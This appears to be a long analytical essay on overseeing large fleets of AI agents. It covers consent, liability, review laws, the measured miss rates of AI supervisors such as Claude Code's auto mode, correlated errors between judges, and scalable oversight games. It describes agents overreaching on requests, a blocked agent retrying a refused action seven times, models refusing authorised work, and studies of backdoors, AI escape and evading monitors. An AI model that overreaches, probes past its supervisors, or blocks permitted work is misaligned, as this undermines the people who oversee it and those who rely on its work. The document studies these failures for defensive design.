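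Consent should also set limits. When someone at Anthropic asked an agent to arrange read-only access to billing data, the agent chose a role with full administrative control. The AI supervisor blocked the action because it could compare that role with the "read-only" limit in the request. The manager should also see the total before she answers. If the agents place 20 orders a day of up to 500 euros each, she is agreeing to as much as 900,000 euros over 90 days.

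Standing consent needs an end date, because prices, suppliers and the agents change. Sixty-two percent of Claude Code's users have either run it with the prompts switched off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Someone who clicks that button is usually thinking about the command on the screen. The manager should also be able to withdraw her consent early, as people in medical research can leave a study at any time.

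Finally, an agent should not pass a permission to another agent without a record. When an orchestrator hands over a task, its instruction appears where the second agent would expect a user's request, so the task looks fully authorised. Claude Code's AI supervisor therefore checks the task at handover, while it can still see that an agent chose it. The record should include the terms of the original consent, and each handover may narrow the permission but never widen it.

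Outside companies need this record too. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), current technical protocols can show that a system authorised an agent to act, but not whether somebody validly granted that authority or who is legally responsible.

Under these rules, the manager's standing consent could be short: "Agent 27 may order gloves from the six listed suppliers, up to 500 euros an order and 10,000 euros in total, until 31 March. Any handover to another agent must be recorded, and I can cancel this at any time."

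Some actions should stay outside any standing consent. Claude Code's AI supervisor is designed never to approve sending a user's code or passwords to an outside service, even if the user asks for it. The user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally instead. An organisation can add its own prohibitions, which is useful when the person giving the instruction has no right to permit the action.

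### When the harm falls on someone else

Millum and Bromwich explain in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* that consent can make permissible an act that would otherwise violate someone's rights. The consent must therefore come from the person who holds the right. A manager can agree to spend the company's money, but she cannot waive a patient's right to privacy, because that right belongs to the patient.

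The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a waiting list for organs. A patient may ask for the next available organ freely and with full understanding, but that doesn't give him a right to one meant for somebody ahead of him. Similarly, the man in Melbourne whose agent cancelled another gym member's place could not have authorised the cancellation, even if the agent had first shown him a perfect approval prompt.

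However, agents do not need permission from everyone they affect. If an ordering agent buys a supplier's last ten boxes of gloves, another clinic may have to wait for the next delivery, but the purchase does not violate that clinic's rights. The company should count such losses when it decides whether an action is worth taking. It has to ask the people affected when acting without their consent would wrong them.

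It is usually practical to ask colleagues for consent. A request to delete a shared file or a running job should go to its owner, not to the person who started the agent. Customers may have already agreed to some things, but not to others. For example, patients who gave a clinic their phone numbers for appointment reminders have not agreed to let an agent share the numbers with an advertiser. The clinic's manager cannot give that permission for them, so the clinic would have to ask each patient.

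Strangers are the hardest case, because an agent may not know who they are. Nobody at OpenAI could have consented on Hugging Face's behalf to the break-in of July 2026. If an action would violate a stranger's rights and nobody can ask for their consent, the agent should not take it.

In an emergency, doctors can treat an unconscious patient without consent, on the assumption that she would agree if she could. An agent that finds patients' records leaking could likewise lock their online accounts before anyone has reached the patients. Most patients would want that, and staff can unlock the accounts later. Presumed consent is a much weaker justification for an action that mainly benefits the company.

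### The moral crumple zone

If the manager clicks yes and the records disappear, the log will show that she approved the action. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the front of a car, which is built to absorb the force of a crash. In a 2019 passage that appears in The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, Elish argues that a person in a complex automated system may take the moral and legal blame when the whole system fails.

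When someone approves a harmful action, often almost anyone in that position would have done the same. About six in seven of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command. If a company replaced a manager who made that mistake, her successor would probably make it too. Blaming her may hide the real causes, such as a prompt with no mention of the missing backup, or a queue of 300 other requests.

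Companies can create crumple zones without meaning to. The Straits Times article mentions reports that Amazon requires senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by less experienced colleagues. Senior engineers can apply their expertise if they have an hour for each change, but if they have to approve fifty in a morning, their sign-off mostly just records who approved the change.

Some individual responsibility is still useful, because people may take less care if they never have to answer for a decision. A fair rule would hold the manager responsible for what she could have known and done. If she had the rewritten prompt, enough time and the authority to refuse, but approved the deletion without reading the prompt, she would be responsible for that. The company would be responsible for the wording of its prompts, how many it sends her and which agents it uses.

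Courts may also look beyond the person who approved an action to the company behind the agent. Blycha and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. They also argue that an agent's unpredictable behaviour does not excuse a company, because it is a known risk of using agents. According to their paper, California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face. The state claims that the company developed and tested its models without adequate safeguards. The suit is against OpenAI, although its on-call staff had seen an early warning and advised that the test could continue.

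### Decisions that the law reserves for people

Most of what the clinic company's agents do, such as ordering gloves, needs no human decision by law. The main rules concern decisions that can seriously affect a particular person:

| Law | What it requires of people | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Limits decisions made solely by automated means, and often lets the person affected ask for a human to intervene | In force |
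| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People must be able to oversee, override and stop high-risk systems, and two people must confirm certain biometric matches | Due from December 2027 |
| California's SB 947 | A person must corroborate a dismissal or disciplinary decision that relies primarily on an automated system | In effect from July 2027 |

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as refusing a loan. A company may fully automate such a decision only if a contract with the person makes that necessary, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed. A supervisor cannot agree on that person's behalf. When the decision relies on a contract or explicit agreement, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result, so the safeguard works like an override that the affected person triggers.

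In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the scope of Article 22 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated how likely people were to repay a loan, and a bank used the score to turn down an applicant. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender makes the final decision. This suggests that a company cannot avoid Article 22 just by adding a person at the end who nearly always follows the machine's output.

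The GDPR may soon change. On 21 October 2026, the member states agreed their position on amending it (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations will begin only after the European Parliament agrees its own position (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*), so Article 22 still applies in its current form.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly requires override, but the people in charge must also be able to understand the system's limits and watch for automation bias. The Act's duties for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, will now apply from December 2027. The EU adopted the new timetable on 29 June 2026, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*.

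The Act is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration and border control. If each reviewer catches half of the false matches and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 75%. The reviews need to be separate because a second reviewer who can see that the first approved a match may simply agree.

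California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, became law on 30 September 2026. It bans employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, as The National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* explains. If an employer relies "primarily" on one, a person has to corroborate the decision. The employer may not use a result that the reviewer cannot corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. This works like consent, because the employer cannot use the automated result to justify a dismissal until somebody has confirmed it. Another California law, AB 1979, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*. In California, the clinic company's agents could suggest a diagnosis, but a dentist would have to make it.

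### Do these laws only produce nominal review?

A person can satisfy a legal duty to review a decision without thinking about it. Ben Green objected that older oversight policies expect people to do something they are generally unable to do, and his objection also applies to laws that impose this duty. According to the Straits Times article, an illusion of human control can be more dangerous than a clear absence of it.

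A careful reviewer could follow California's law on automated workplace decisions and still confirm a system's mistake. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* says that people must bring their own evidence and cannot merely approve the automated decision. But the wording quoted by the National Law Review also allows them to corroborate a result with the same data the system used, and those data could be wrong. An earlier version of the bill required an "independent investigation", according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The final law also does not define "primarily", so an employer might claim that it had only consulted the system.

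The penalty, which CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) gives as $500 per violation, may be too small to change much by itself. If an employer expects to be caught one time in 20, the average fine for skipping a proper review is $25, which is less than the review would cost if it took $60 of staff time. However, CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) notes that the state can also order remedies such as reinstating the employee, which could cost far more.

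Laws can make review less of a formality by specifying what the reviewer must check. In an example from The National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills*, a system that reads timecards flags an employee for chronic absence. The reviewer checks the employee's file and finds that they were on protected leave, so the employer cannot use the result. A reviewer who looked only at the timecards would have seen the same absences as the system.

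The law also gives the affected employee a chance to check the decision. An employer that relied primarily on an automated system must tell the employee so, confirm that a person corroborated the result, and name someone to contact. The employee can ask for a description of the data about them that the system used. A dismissed employee has a strong reason to look for mistakes and knows facts that a reviewer may not, such as the dates of their leave. But this check comes after the dismissal and helps only people with the time and confidence to object.

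Employers can test whether their reviewers check what they approve. Suppose a system is wrong about 5% of the employees it flags, and an attentive reviewer catches half of those errors. In 200 cases, that reviewer would reject about five on average, and the chance of rejecting none would be less than 1%, so a reviewer who has approved all 200 is probably not checking. An employer that doesn't know the system's error rate can plant a few cases with known mistakes.

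Thorough review is also more practical for dismissals than for most agent decisions, because the number of dismissals depends on the number of employees, not the number of agents. A company that dismisses 40 people a year could spend two hours reviewing each case and use only 80 hours of staff time, whether it runs ten agents or ten thousand.

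## Can AI supervisors carry the load?

A company can spend two hours reviewing each of 40 dismissals a year, but its agents take far too many routine actions for that. If 1,000 agents each take 100 actions an hour that need checking, a person who spent 20 seconds on each action would need 556 hours to check one hour's actions. AI supervisors can check that many. Whether they can do it well enough depends on how often they make mistakes and whether several supervisors make the same ones.

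### How auto mode checks an action

Claude Code's auto mode is a widely used AI supervisor with published error rates. By 12 November 2026 it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic describes three steps:

1. Fixed rules let low-risk actions through, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project.
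2. A fast filter looks at every other action and answers only whether to block it. Its instructions are to block when in doubt.
3. If the filter would block the action, a slower check looks at the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.

Most actions don't need the slower of the two checks, which keeps overhead low. Neither check receives the web pages and files the agent has read, because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. A separate scan looks for such instructions and warns the agent about them.

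Auto mode also checks handoffs between agents. It can refuse a task at handover, and when the results come back, it reviews everything the second agent did, since something that agent read during the task may have misled it. If this review finds a problem, the first agent still receives the results with a warning attached, so the protection depends on that agent taking the warning seriously.

In March 2026 Anthropic published these error rates:

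| Test | Fast filter alone | Filter and slower check |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked, out of 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions missed, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data missed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check can only release actions the filter has stopped. It removes most of the false blocks but also releases some harmful actions the filter had caught.

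### What 52 cases can establish

The 17% miss rate comes from nine misses in 52 cases. Even if the 52 were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30% (a 95% confidence interval). Anthropic would need about 220 cases to estimate it to within five percentage points. The estimate of the false-block rate is much more precise, at between 0.3% and 0.5%, because it comes from 10,000 actions.

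The 52 cases were not a random sample either. Anthropic took them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so the set leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. Other tests have given very different miss rates:

| Harmful actions in the test | Missed by auto mode |
|---|---|
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Attacks written by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
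| Clearly dangerous commands planted in a coding study | 11% |
| Real overreaching actions | 17% |
| Actions that went too far on deliberately vague requests | 70.3% |

Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack auto mode. Auto mode missed 12% of Apollo's attacks before Anthropic strengthened the supervisor. Among the second-round attacks that were new to Anthropic, the strengthened version caught about half of those the earlier version would have missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version would have caught.

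The figure for vague requests comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test with 128 requests. Each request made the user's aim clear but left open how much the agent should change or how much risk it could take. The AI supervisor missed 70.3% of the harmful actions it checked and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones it checked. The overall miss rate was 81.0%, because more than a third of all actions were edits to project files, which a rule allows without a check. Ji and colleagues say their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, since they chose much harder cases. They also ran their test before the improvements that followed Apollo's attacks.

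Auto mode seems to do best when an action looks dangerous by itself and worst when the danger depends on what the user meant. The table cannot prove this because tests of agents differ in their tasks, threats and reporting, as Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*. A company that wants to know its miss rate has to test the supervisor on its own agents' work.

AI supervisors miss some harmful commands because they see the command but not its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests a supervisor that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the system and then reads a short report of what changed. In one case, a user asked for a routine database update, and the command also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed it, but the new supervisor blocked it after the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. A typical approval took 3.2 seconds.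 The method works only for effects that a copy can reproduce, which excludes effects such as a patient's reaction to an email.

### Four hundred false blocks an hour

At a false-block rate of 0.4%, 100,000 checked actions an hour would produce 400 false blocks an hour. If each one went to a person who needed two minutes to answer, the company would need more than 13 people doing nothing else, compared with 283 if it used the fast filter alone.

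Auto mode avoids most of these calls because a blocked agent first looks for a safer route, and according to Anthropic, a false block usually leads to just one retry. A person is called in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. An agent with 100 checked actions an hour would get a false block every two and a half hours on average, so it would take about 50 hours to reach 20. Few agents would reach the 20-block limit in a session of one working day. But 1,000 agents in endless sessions would together reach it 20 times an hour, which would keep one manager busy two-thirds of the time.

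Retrying is safe only if the agent changes its approach. In one run in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a test of four coding agents, an agent kept trying until an automatic gate had refused it seven times. The gate blocked every attempt, but an AI supervisor with a 17% miss rate might not. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one would succeed is 43% after three attempts and 73% after seven. The limit on consecutive blocks is therefore a safeguard as well as a way to help an agent that is stuck.

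Sending every blocked action to a person would also recreate approval fatigue. Suppose one checked action in 1,000 is harmful. Each hour the AI supervisor would stop 83 harmful actions, let 17 through and block 400 harmless ones. Only about one block in six would be correct, so a reviewer would soon get used to overturning blocks. If one action in 10,000 were harmful, only about one block in 50 would be correct.

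Other AI models may be more cautious than auto mode. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tested models from several developers on whether an agent should go ahead with an action. The models wrongly refused authorised work 471 times and wrongly allowed an action only 15 times. They did worst on cases that raised a real risk but where the available evidence had already ruled it out. A supervisor this cautious might block the clinic company from deleting old patient records even after the log showed a tested backup. It would be safe but would hold up authorised work, and staff might respond by switching it off.

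### Warnings that never reach the top

A company with 10,000 agents could arrange its AI supervisors in levels, like managers in a large firm. If each one oversees ten subordinates, the company needs 1,000 supervisors for the agents, then 100, 10 and 1 at the levels above. That makes 1,111 AI supervisors in four levels, with a person above them all.

Each level has to decide which warnings to pass on. If each passes on 90% of the real ones, the share that reaches the person is

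0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 66%

A third of the real warnings never reach the top, even though every supervisor passes on nine out of ten. For 95% to get there, each level would have to pass on 98.7%. Having fewer levels would also help. With 100 subordinates per supervisor, the company needs only 101 supervisors in two levels, and 81% of the warnings reach the top. That assumes a supervisor passes on the same share of warnings when it watches 100 agents as when it watches ten.

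The AI supervisors cannot pass every warning on to the person. Suppose the agents cause 10,000 false warnings and ten real ones a day, and there are four levels of supervisors. If each level passed on 90% of both kinds, the person would receive more than 6,500 warnings a day. If each level passed on 90% of the real warnings but only 20% of the false ones, she would receive about 16 false warnings and six or seven real ones. She could read them all, but three or four real warnings a day would never reach her.

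OpenAI has reported filtering on a similar scale. According to IT Brief Australia, its AI monitor examined tens of millions of records from the company's own coding agents in five months. About 1,000 conversations, roughly seven a day, raised moderate-severity alerts and went to staff. Many came from OpenAI's deliberate tests. OpenAI says the monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately. That is encouraging, but employees report only what they notice, so they and the monitor may have missed some of the same cases.

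A company can protect its most serious warnings by letting them skip levels. If a supervisor on the lowest level can alert the person directly when an agent tries to switch off a log, only one level can lose that warning, and 90% arrive instead of 66%. This works only for a short list of serious events, because a long list would again send the person too many warnings. Skipping levels also doesn't help when the lowest supervisor misses the problem, so the company might add a second supervisor to check the same agents.

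### Why extra checkers add less than expected

If two AI supervisors each miss 17% of harmful actions and their mistakes are independent, both miss only 2.9% (0.17 × 0.17). If the two are exact copies that always give the same answer, both miss 17%, and the extra one adds nothing. Most pairs fall in between. For two supervisors with the same miss rate p, the chance that both miss a harmful action is

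p² + ρp(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, from 0 for independent mistakes to 1 for identical ones. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study in which AI judges checked product information for online shops, provides realistic values. The average correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families.

| Additional supervisor | Correlation | Harmful actions that both miss |
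|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 2.9% |
| Different model family | 0.34 | 7.7% |
| Same model family | 0.53 | 10.4% |
| Exact copy | 1 | 17% |

Adding a second supervisor from another model family would cut the misses by more than half, but the pair would still miss more than twice as many as two independent supervisors would. The middle rows are only illustrations, because mistakes about shopping data may not be correlated in the same way as mistakes about dangerous commands. If either supervisor can block an action, the second could add up to 400 false blocks an hour.

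Models make similar mistakes partly because developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods. A misconception common in that text can then turn up in all of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed more on wrong answers if they had the same developer, the same basic design or a similar size. It also found that more accurate models made more similar errors, as did *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025). Better models would make each supervisor more reliable, but a second supervisor might then catch a smaller share of the mistakes the first one misses.

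The same problem limits large panels. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. To estimate how many independent votes a panel is worth, he used the formula

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 votes. At that correlation, no panel could be worth more than about 2.6 votes, however many judges it had. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Even when the nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

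In Kohli's tests, the best single judge did about as well as the whole panel or better, but in *SynthAVE*, a panel of 21 judges beat each of its members, although it was worth only about 2.6 independent votes. Extra judges can be useful, but unanimous agreement among AI supervisors is weaker evidence than the same number of independent votes would be. Kohli chose sentences on which people often disagree, however, and models may find dangerous commands easier to judge.

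An AI supervisor can also share blind spots with the agent it checks. In one comparison by Goel and colleagues, a Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% compared with 41%). Across nine judges, models more similar to the judge received higher scores, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

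The effect can be stronger when a model checks its own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate actions, either in a new conversation or in the one where the model had just acted. Models often rated the same action as safer when they had just taken it in that conversation. In one setting, this made them five times as likely to approve code that followed a planted malicious instruction. Telling a model that it had written the code did not produce the effect by itself, and longer reasoning did not reliably remove it. A company should therefore have its AI supervisor judge each action in a fresh context. It should also test the supervisor on actions from the agents it will oversee, because Khullar and colleagues found that tests with other models' actions can make a self-check look better than it is.

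Different kinds of checks are less likely to fail together. A misleading product description could cause an AI supervisor that reads the order to make a mistake, but it would not affect an ordinary program that adds up spending. The clinic company would probably gain more from such a program than from a third AI supervisor reading the same log.

### Can a weaker AI oversee a stronger one?

A company may want a small, cheap model to supervise a more capable one, and agents may eventually become more capable than any supervisor the company trusts. Research on "scalable oversight" looks for methods that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one (*Confirmation bias*, 2025). One proposed method is debate, in which two strong models argue opposite sides and a weaker judge decides who is right.

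Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the chance of success depends on the gap in ability. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent should win one game in 11. Models played four games in which one side tried to defeat oversight and the other tried to prevent it. From the results, the researchers estimated how often oversight would succeed against an AI rated 400 points higher in general ability:

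| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

The result for debate is hardly better than chance, since a judge who tossed a coin would get half the debates right. The estimates already assume the best use of nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, as with the warnings that have to pass through several levels.

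In two of the games, Debate and Wargames, greater ability helped overseers but not their opponents. In Backdoor Code, it helped attackers more than overseers, because stronger models more often produced a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot. The choice of task therefore matters as well as the gap in ability, and a company could favour checks that become easier as its supervisors improve.

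These percentages are weak evidence of the miss rate of a system like auto mode. Engels and colleagues told the models to deceive, used simple games, and calculated multi-step success rates from single-step measurements. The models, such as GPT-4o, are also old now. Anthropic tuned auto mode mainly for agents that misunderstand a task or go too far while trying to help, and said in March 2026 that it did not see agents pursuing their own goals in practice. The games are a warning about that harder case, in which an agent works against its supervisor.

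Later work comes closer to how agents are used. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a method with formal guarantees for agents that take many actions in sequence. It builds on conformal prediction, a family of techniques that use past cases to keep the error rate below a chosen limit. Such guarantees usually require new cases to resemble past ones, which may not hold for agents whose tasks change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods, such as debate, in production.

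### Does this solve the problem or move it?

The case for AI supervisors is strongest for routine actions, because nobody can provide 556 hours of human attention for each hour of work. AI supervisors also caught far more planted commands than people did. In Vorwerck's *Running auto mode in production* (2026), a set of customer accounts that Anthropic published, the company says Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when necessary.

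The objection is that somebody has to supervise the AI supervisor, which, as Willison noted, still misses some dangerous commands. A shared supervisor can also repeat one mistake across many agents. If it misreads a rule about cartons and boxes, it may approve the same bad order from 1,000 agents in a few minutes. Ten tired human reviewers would probably not all miss it. An update to the supervisor can also change all its decisions overnight.

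Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different actions. Without an AI supervisor, a glove order that the supplier will take back would usually get no review at all, so a miss rate of 17% is a large improvement. That rate is far too high for deleting records that have no backup. If agents mistakenly attempted ten such deletions a year, the chance that at least one got through would be about 84%. Deletions of this kind should still wait for a person's informed consent, with the AI supervisor as an additional check.

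### What people still have to do

People have to set the limits, because an AI supervisor can compare an action with a rule but has no authority to decide what the company will risk. Engineers at Nuro forbid the most dangerous commands outright. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people, according to Vorwerck. People also have to set limits where they will take effect. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* notes that when an agent in auto mode starts another agent, auto mode replaces the second agent's own permission setting, so a company can't rely on that setting to impose stricter rules.

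People also have to decide the cases that AI supervisors escalate, especially those that depend on what somebody meant or whose interests come first, where auto mode seems weakest. The company should keep the number of escalated cases low enough that people can read each one carefully, and the AI supervisor should say what it could not settle instead of just asking for approval.

Auditing the AI supervisors is a third duty, and reading a random sample of approved actions is a slow way to do it. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and the supervisor misses 17% of those, only about one approved action in 5,900 is harmful. An auditor would need to read more than 17,000 approved actions to have a 95% chance of finding one. Planting about 220 harmful actions in a test environment would measure the miss rate to within five percentage points. The auditor should include vague requests as well as obvious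 dangers in the test, count the harmless actions that the supervisor blocks, and repeat the test whenever the agents or the supervisor change.

Finally, a person has to be able to stop the whole collective without going through the AI supervisors. If a stop order passed down the same four levels and each supervisor relayed it correctly 90% of the time, only about 66% of the 10,000 agents would receive it, and more than 3,400 would keep working. Withdrawing the agents' credentials centrally avoids this because it does not depend on supervisors relaying the order.

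## How would this work for a system of 1,000 agents?

Suppose the clinic company has grown to 200 clinics and runs 1,000 agents, some maintaining its software and the rest ordering supplies. Three supervisors oversee them during an eight-hour day. The company and its numbers are invented, but they show roughly how much oversight three people can provide.

### 160,000 actions and 1,008 minutes

Each agent takes 20 consequential actions an hour, meaning actions that change something outside its own notes. That makes 160,000 a day. The supervisors work 1,440 minutes between them but plan to be busy for only 70% of that time, because delays grow quickly beyond it. This leaves 1,008 minutes of attention a day, or about 0.4 seconds per action. They divide it among three jobs:

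| Job | Minutes a day | What the time allows |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | 504 | About 50 decisions at 10 minutes each |
| Audits | 252 | 84 audits at 3 minutes each |
| Stops and investigation | 252 | Dealing with faults as they arise |

Fifty consent decisions cover one action in 3,200. All the others go ahead, or fail to, without a person deciding beforehand.

If one action in 100 is faulty, a day's 84 random audits have a 57% chance of including at least one fault. If one in 1,000 is faulty, the chance is 8% on any one day but 81% over 20 working days. The audits can therefore reveal a rare fault that keeps recurring, though probably not on the day it starts.

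The supervisors also have to choose which actions to sample. Suppose nine in ten actions are edits to separate copies of the software, which the company can discard. If the supervisors sampled from all actions, about 76 of the 84 audits would be of those edits, so they sample only from the other 16,000 actions.

On a quiet day, they can fill the last quarter of their time with other work, as long as they can drop that work immediately.

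The supervisors also swap jobs during the day. The EU allows airport screeners to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how their performance changes over time. With a similar limit, each supervisor would do her 28 audits in four or five sessions.

### Sorting the company's decisions

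The company sorts its decisions by comparing the effort of asking with the loss that asking would prevent. Besides override and consent, it uses automatic permission, where a fixed rule allows the action, and prohibition, where no agent may take the action.

| Decision | Arrangement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a separate copy of the software | Automatic permission | The company can discard the copy |
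| Order from a named supplier, up to 500 euros | Override, under standing consent | The supplier takes back unopened boxes |
| Install a tested fix at one clinic | Override | Staff can restore the old version in minutes |
| Install a fix at all 200 clinics | Consent | A fault would stop every clinic |
| Buy from a new supplier | Consent | A bad batch could harm patients |
| Give an agent more money or access | Consent | It affects everything the agent does later |
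| Send patients' records to an advertiser | Prohibition | The company cannot waive patients' rights |
| Switch off part of the action log | Prohibition | A technician can do it by hand on the rare day it is necessary |

A smaller company could let its agents ask for permission to switch off part of the log. This company's staff can make only 50 decisions a day, and they would rather not use any on a request that is almost never justified.

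The three kinds of consent decision produce about 30 requests a day, and the AI supervisors escalate about ten more. That leaves capacity for another ten when volume is high.

### Two hundred orders that each looked normal

A software agent installs a fix at one clinic. The fix also changes the stock database that all 200 clinics share, and the database stops counting goods in transit. Ordering agents across the company start to reorder gloves they have already bought. The AI supervisor allows each order because it costs 100 euros, goes to a named supplier and falls within the standing consent.

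The company usually spends 4,000 euros a day on gloves. Its payment system blocks further orders for any product once the agents' combined spending on it reaches three times the usual daily amount.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 9:58 | The agent installs the fix |
| 10:00 | Glove spending stands at 1,000 euros, and duplicate orders begin at five a minute |
| 10:22 | Spending reaches 12,000 euros. The payment system refuses further glove orders and alerts the supervisor on duty |
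| 10:30 | She finds duplicate orders for other products too, and pauses all the ordering agents. Regular anaesthetic deliveries continue |
| 11:20 | A second supervisor has traced the fault to the fix and restored the old version |
| 11:30 | The first supervisor has cancelled the duplicate orders |
| 12:00 | After a half-hour trial at one clinic, the ordering agents resume everywhere |

By 10:30 the agents had placed 110 duplicate orders for gloves and 90 for other products. The day's audits might have included one of them, but the auditor would have seen a normal purchase. Without the shared limit, the agents could have bought another 199,000 euros' worth of gloves by five o'clock.

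The supervisor stopped only the ordering agents, the smallest group that covered the fault. The software agents kept working, although the installing agent's other recent fixes were worth checking.

The repair was possible only because the company had prepared for it. Cancelling 200 orders by hand at five minutes each would have taken 1,000 minutes, almost all of the team's attention for the day, and the suppliers accept cancellations for only two hours. Instead, software compiled one list of duplicates for each of the six suppliers, and the supervisor checked and sent the lists in an hour.

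The two supervisors spent 148 minutes on the stop, the search, the cancellations and the trial, and another 22 explaining the episode to the finance department. They used 170 of the 252 minutes set aside for such work, so a second fault of this size on the same day would have reduced the time available for consent or audits.

The company also has to correct its rule. The rule classified the fix as a change to one clinic because the agent installed it there, although the database served all 200 clinics. From now on, any change to a shared database needs consent.

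### Ten, a hundred and ten thousand agents

With the same three supervisors and the same division of time, the totals change as follows:

| Agents | Actions a day | Attention per action | Actions per consent decision | Actions per audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,600 | 38 seconds | 32 | 19 |
| 100 | 16,000 | 3.8 seconds | 320 | 190 |
| 1,000 | 160,000 | 0.4 seconds | 3,200 | 1,900 |
| 10,000 | 1,600,000 | 0.04 seconds | 32,000 | 19,000 |

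Reading every action is the first oversight method to fail. At 20 seconds per action, the team could read about 3,000 actions a day, which is the work of 18 of the 1,000 agents. With ten agents, the team could read everything with time to spare, though they would probably tire of it.

Informed consent stays workable with many more agents because so few actions need it. If requests grow in proportion to the number of agents, the team reaches its limit of 50 requests a day at about 1,250 agents. With 10,000 agents, there would be 400 requests a day, and each would get 76 seconds of review instead of ten minutes. The approval log would look the same, but the approvals would no longer be informed. To keep the ten-minute reviews, the company would need 24 supervisors or far fewer requests.

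The team runs out of time for investigation only at a still larger number of agents. If 1,000 agents cause one fault like the duplicate orders each week, 10,000 might cause two each working day. Investigating both would take 340 minutes, and the team has 252. On that assumption, the team could investigate every fault for up to about 7,400 agents.

Audits work for estimating how common a fault is in a system of any size, because the sample needed hardly depends on the number of agents. But they are a poor way to catch individual faults, even with only 100 agents. If one action in 1,000 is faulty, 100 agents take 16 faulty actions a day, and the audits find one of them about every 12 days.

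The spending limit scales best. If the company had ten times as many clinics and agents, its usual spending and the duplicate orders would both be ten times larger, so the limit would still trip after 22 minutes. The losses before the stop would also be ten times larger, and a company that couldn't afford them would need a tighter limit.

Each supervisor in this case is responsible for 333 agents. That is far more than the 20 to 30 that banks expect one employee to supervise, according to a McKinsey report described by Banking Dive. McKinsey's *Banking's agentic AI opportunity* includes a scenario with about 20 agents per person. These figures are forecasts, not measurements of how many agents a person can oversee. Even with one supervisor for every 20 agents, the supervisor would have only about six seconds for each action, so the company would still have to decide which actions to leave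 unread.

### Hiding known cases in real work

The design assumes that a supervisor who spends ten minutes on a harmful request will usually stop it. The company can test this by planting harmful requests among the real ones. Approving a planted request must have no effect, as in Anthropic's experiment, which changed only the text that testers saw.

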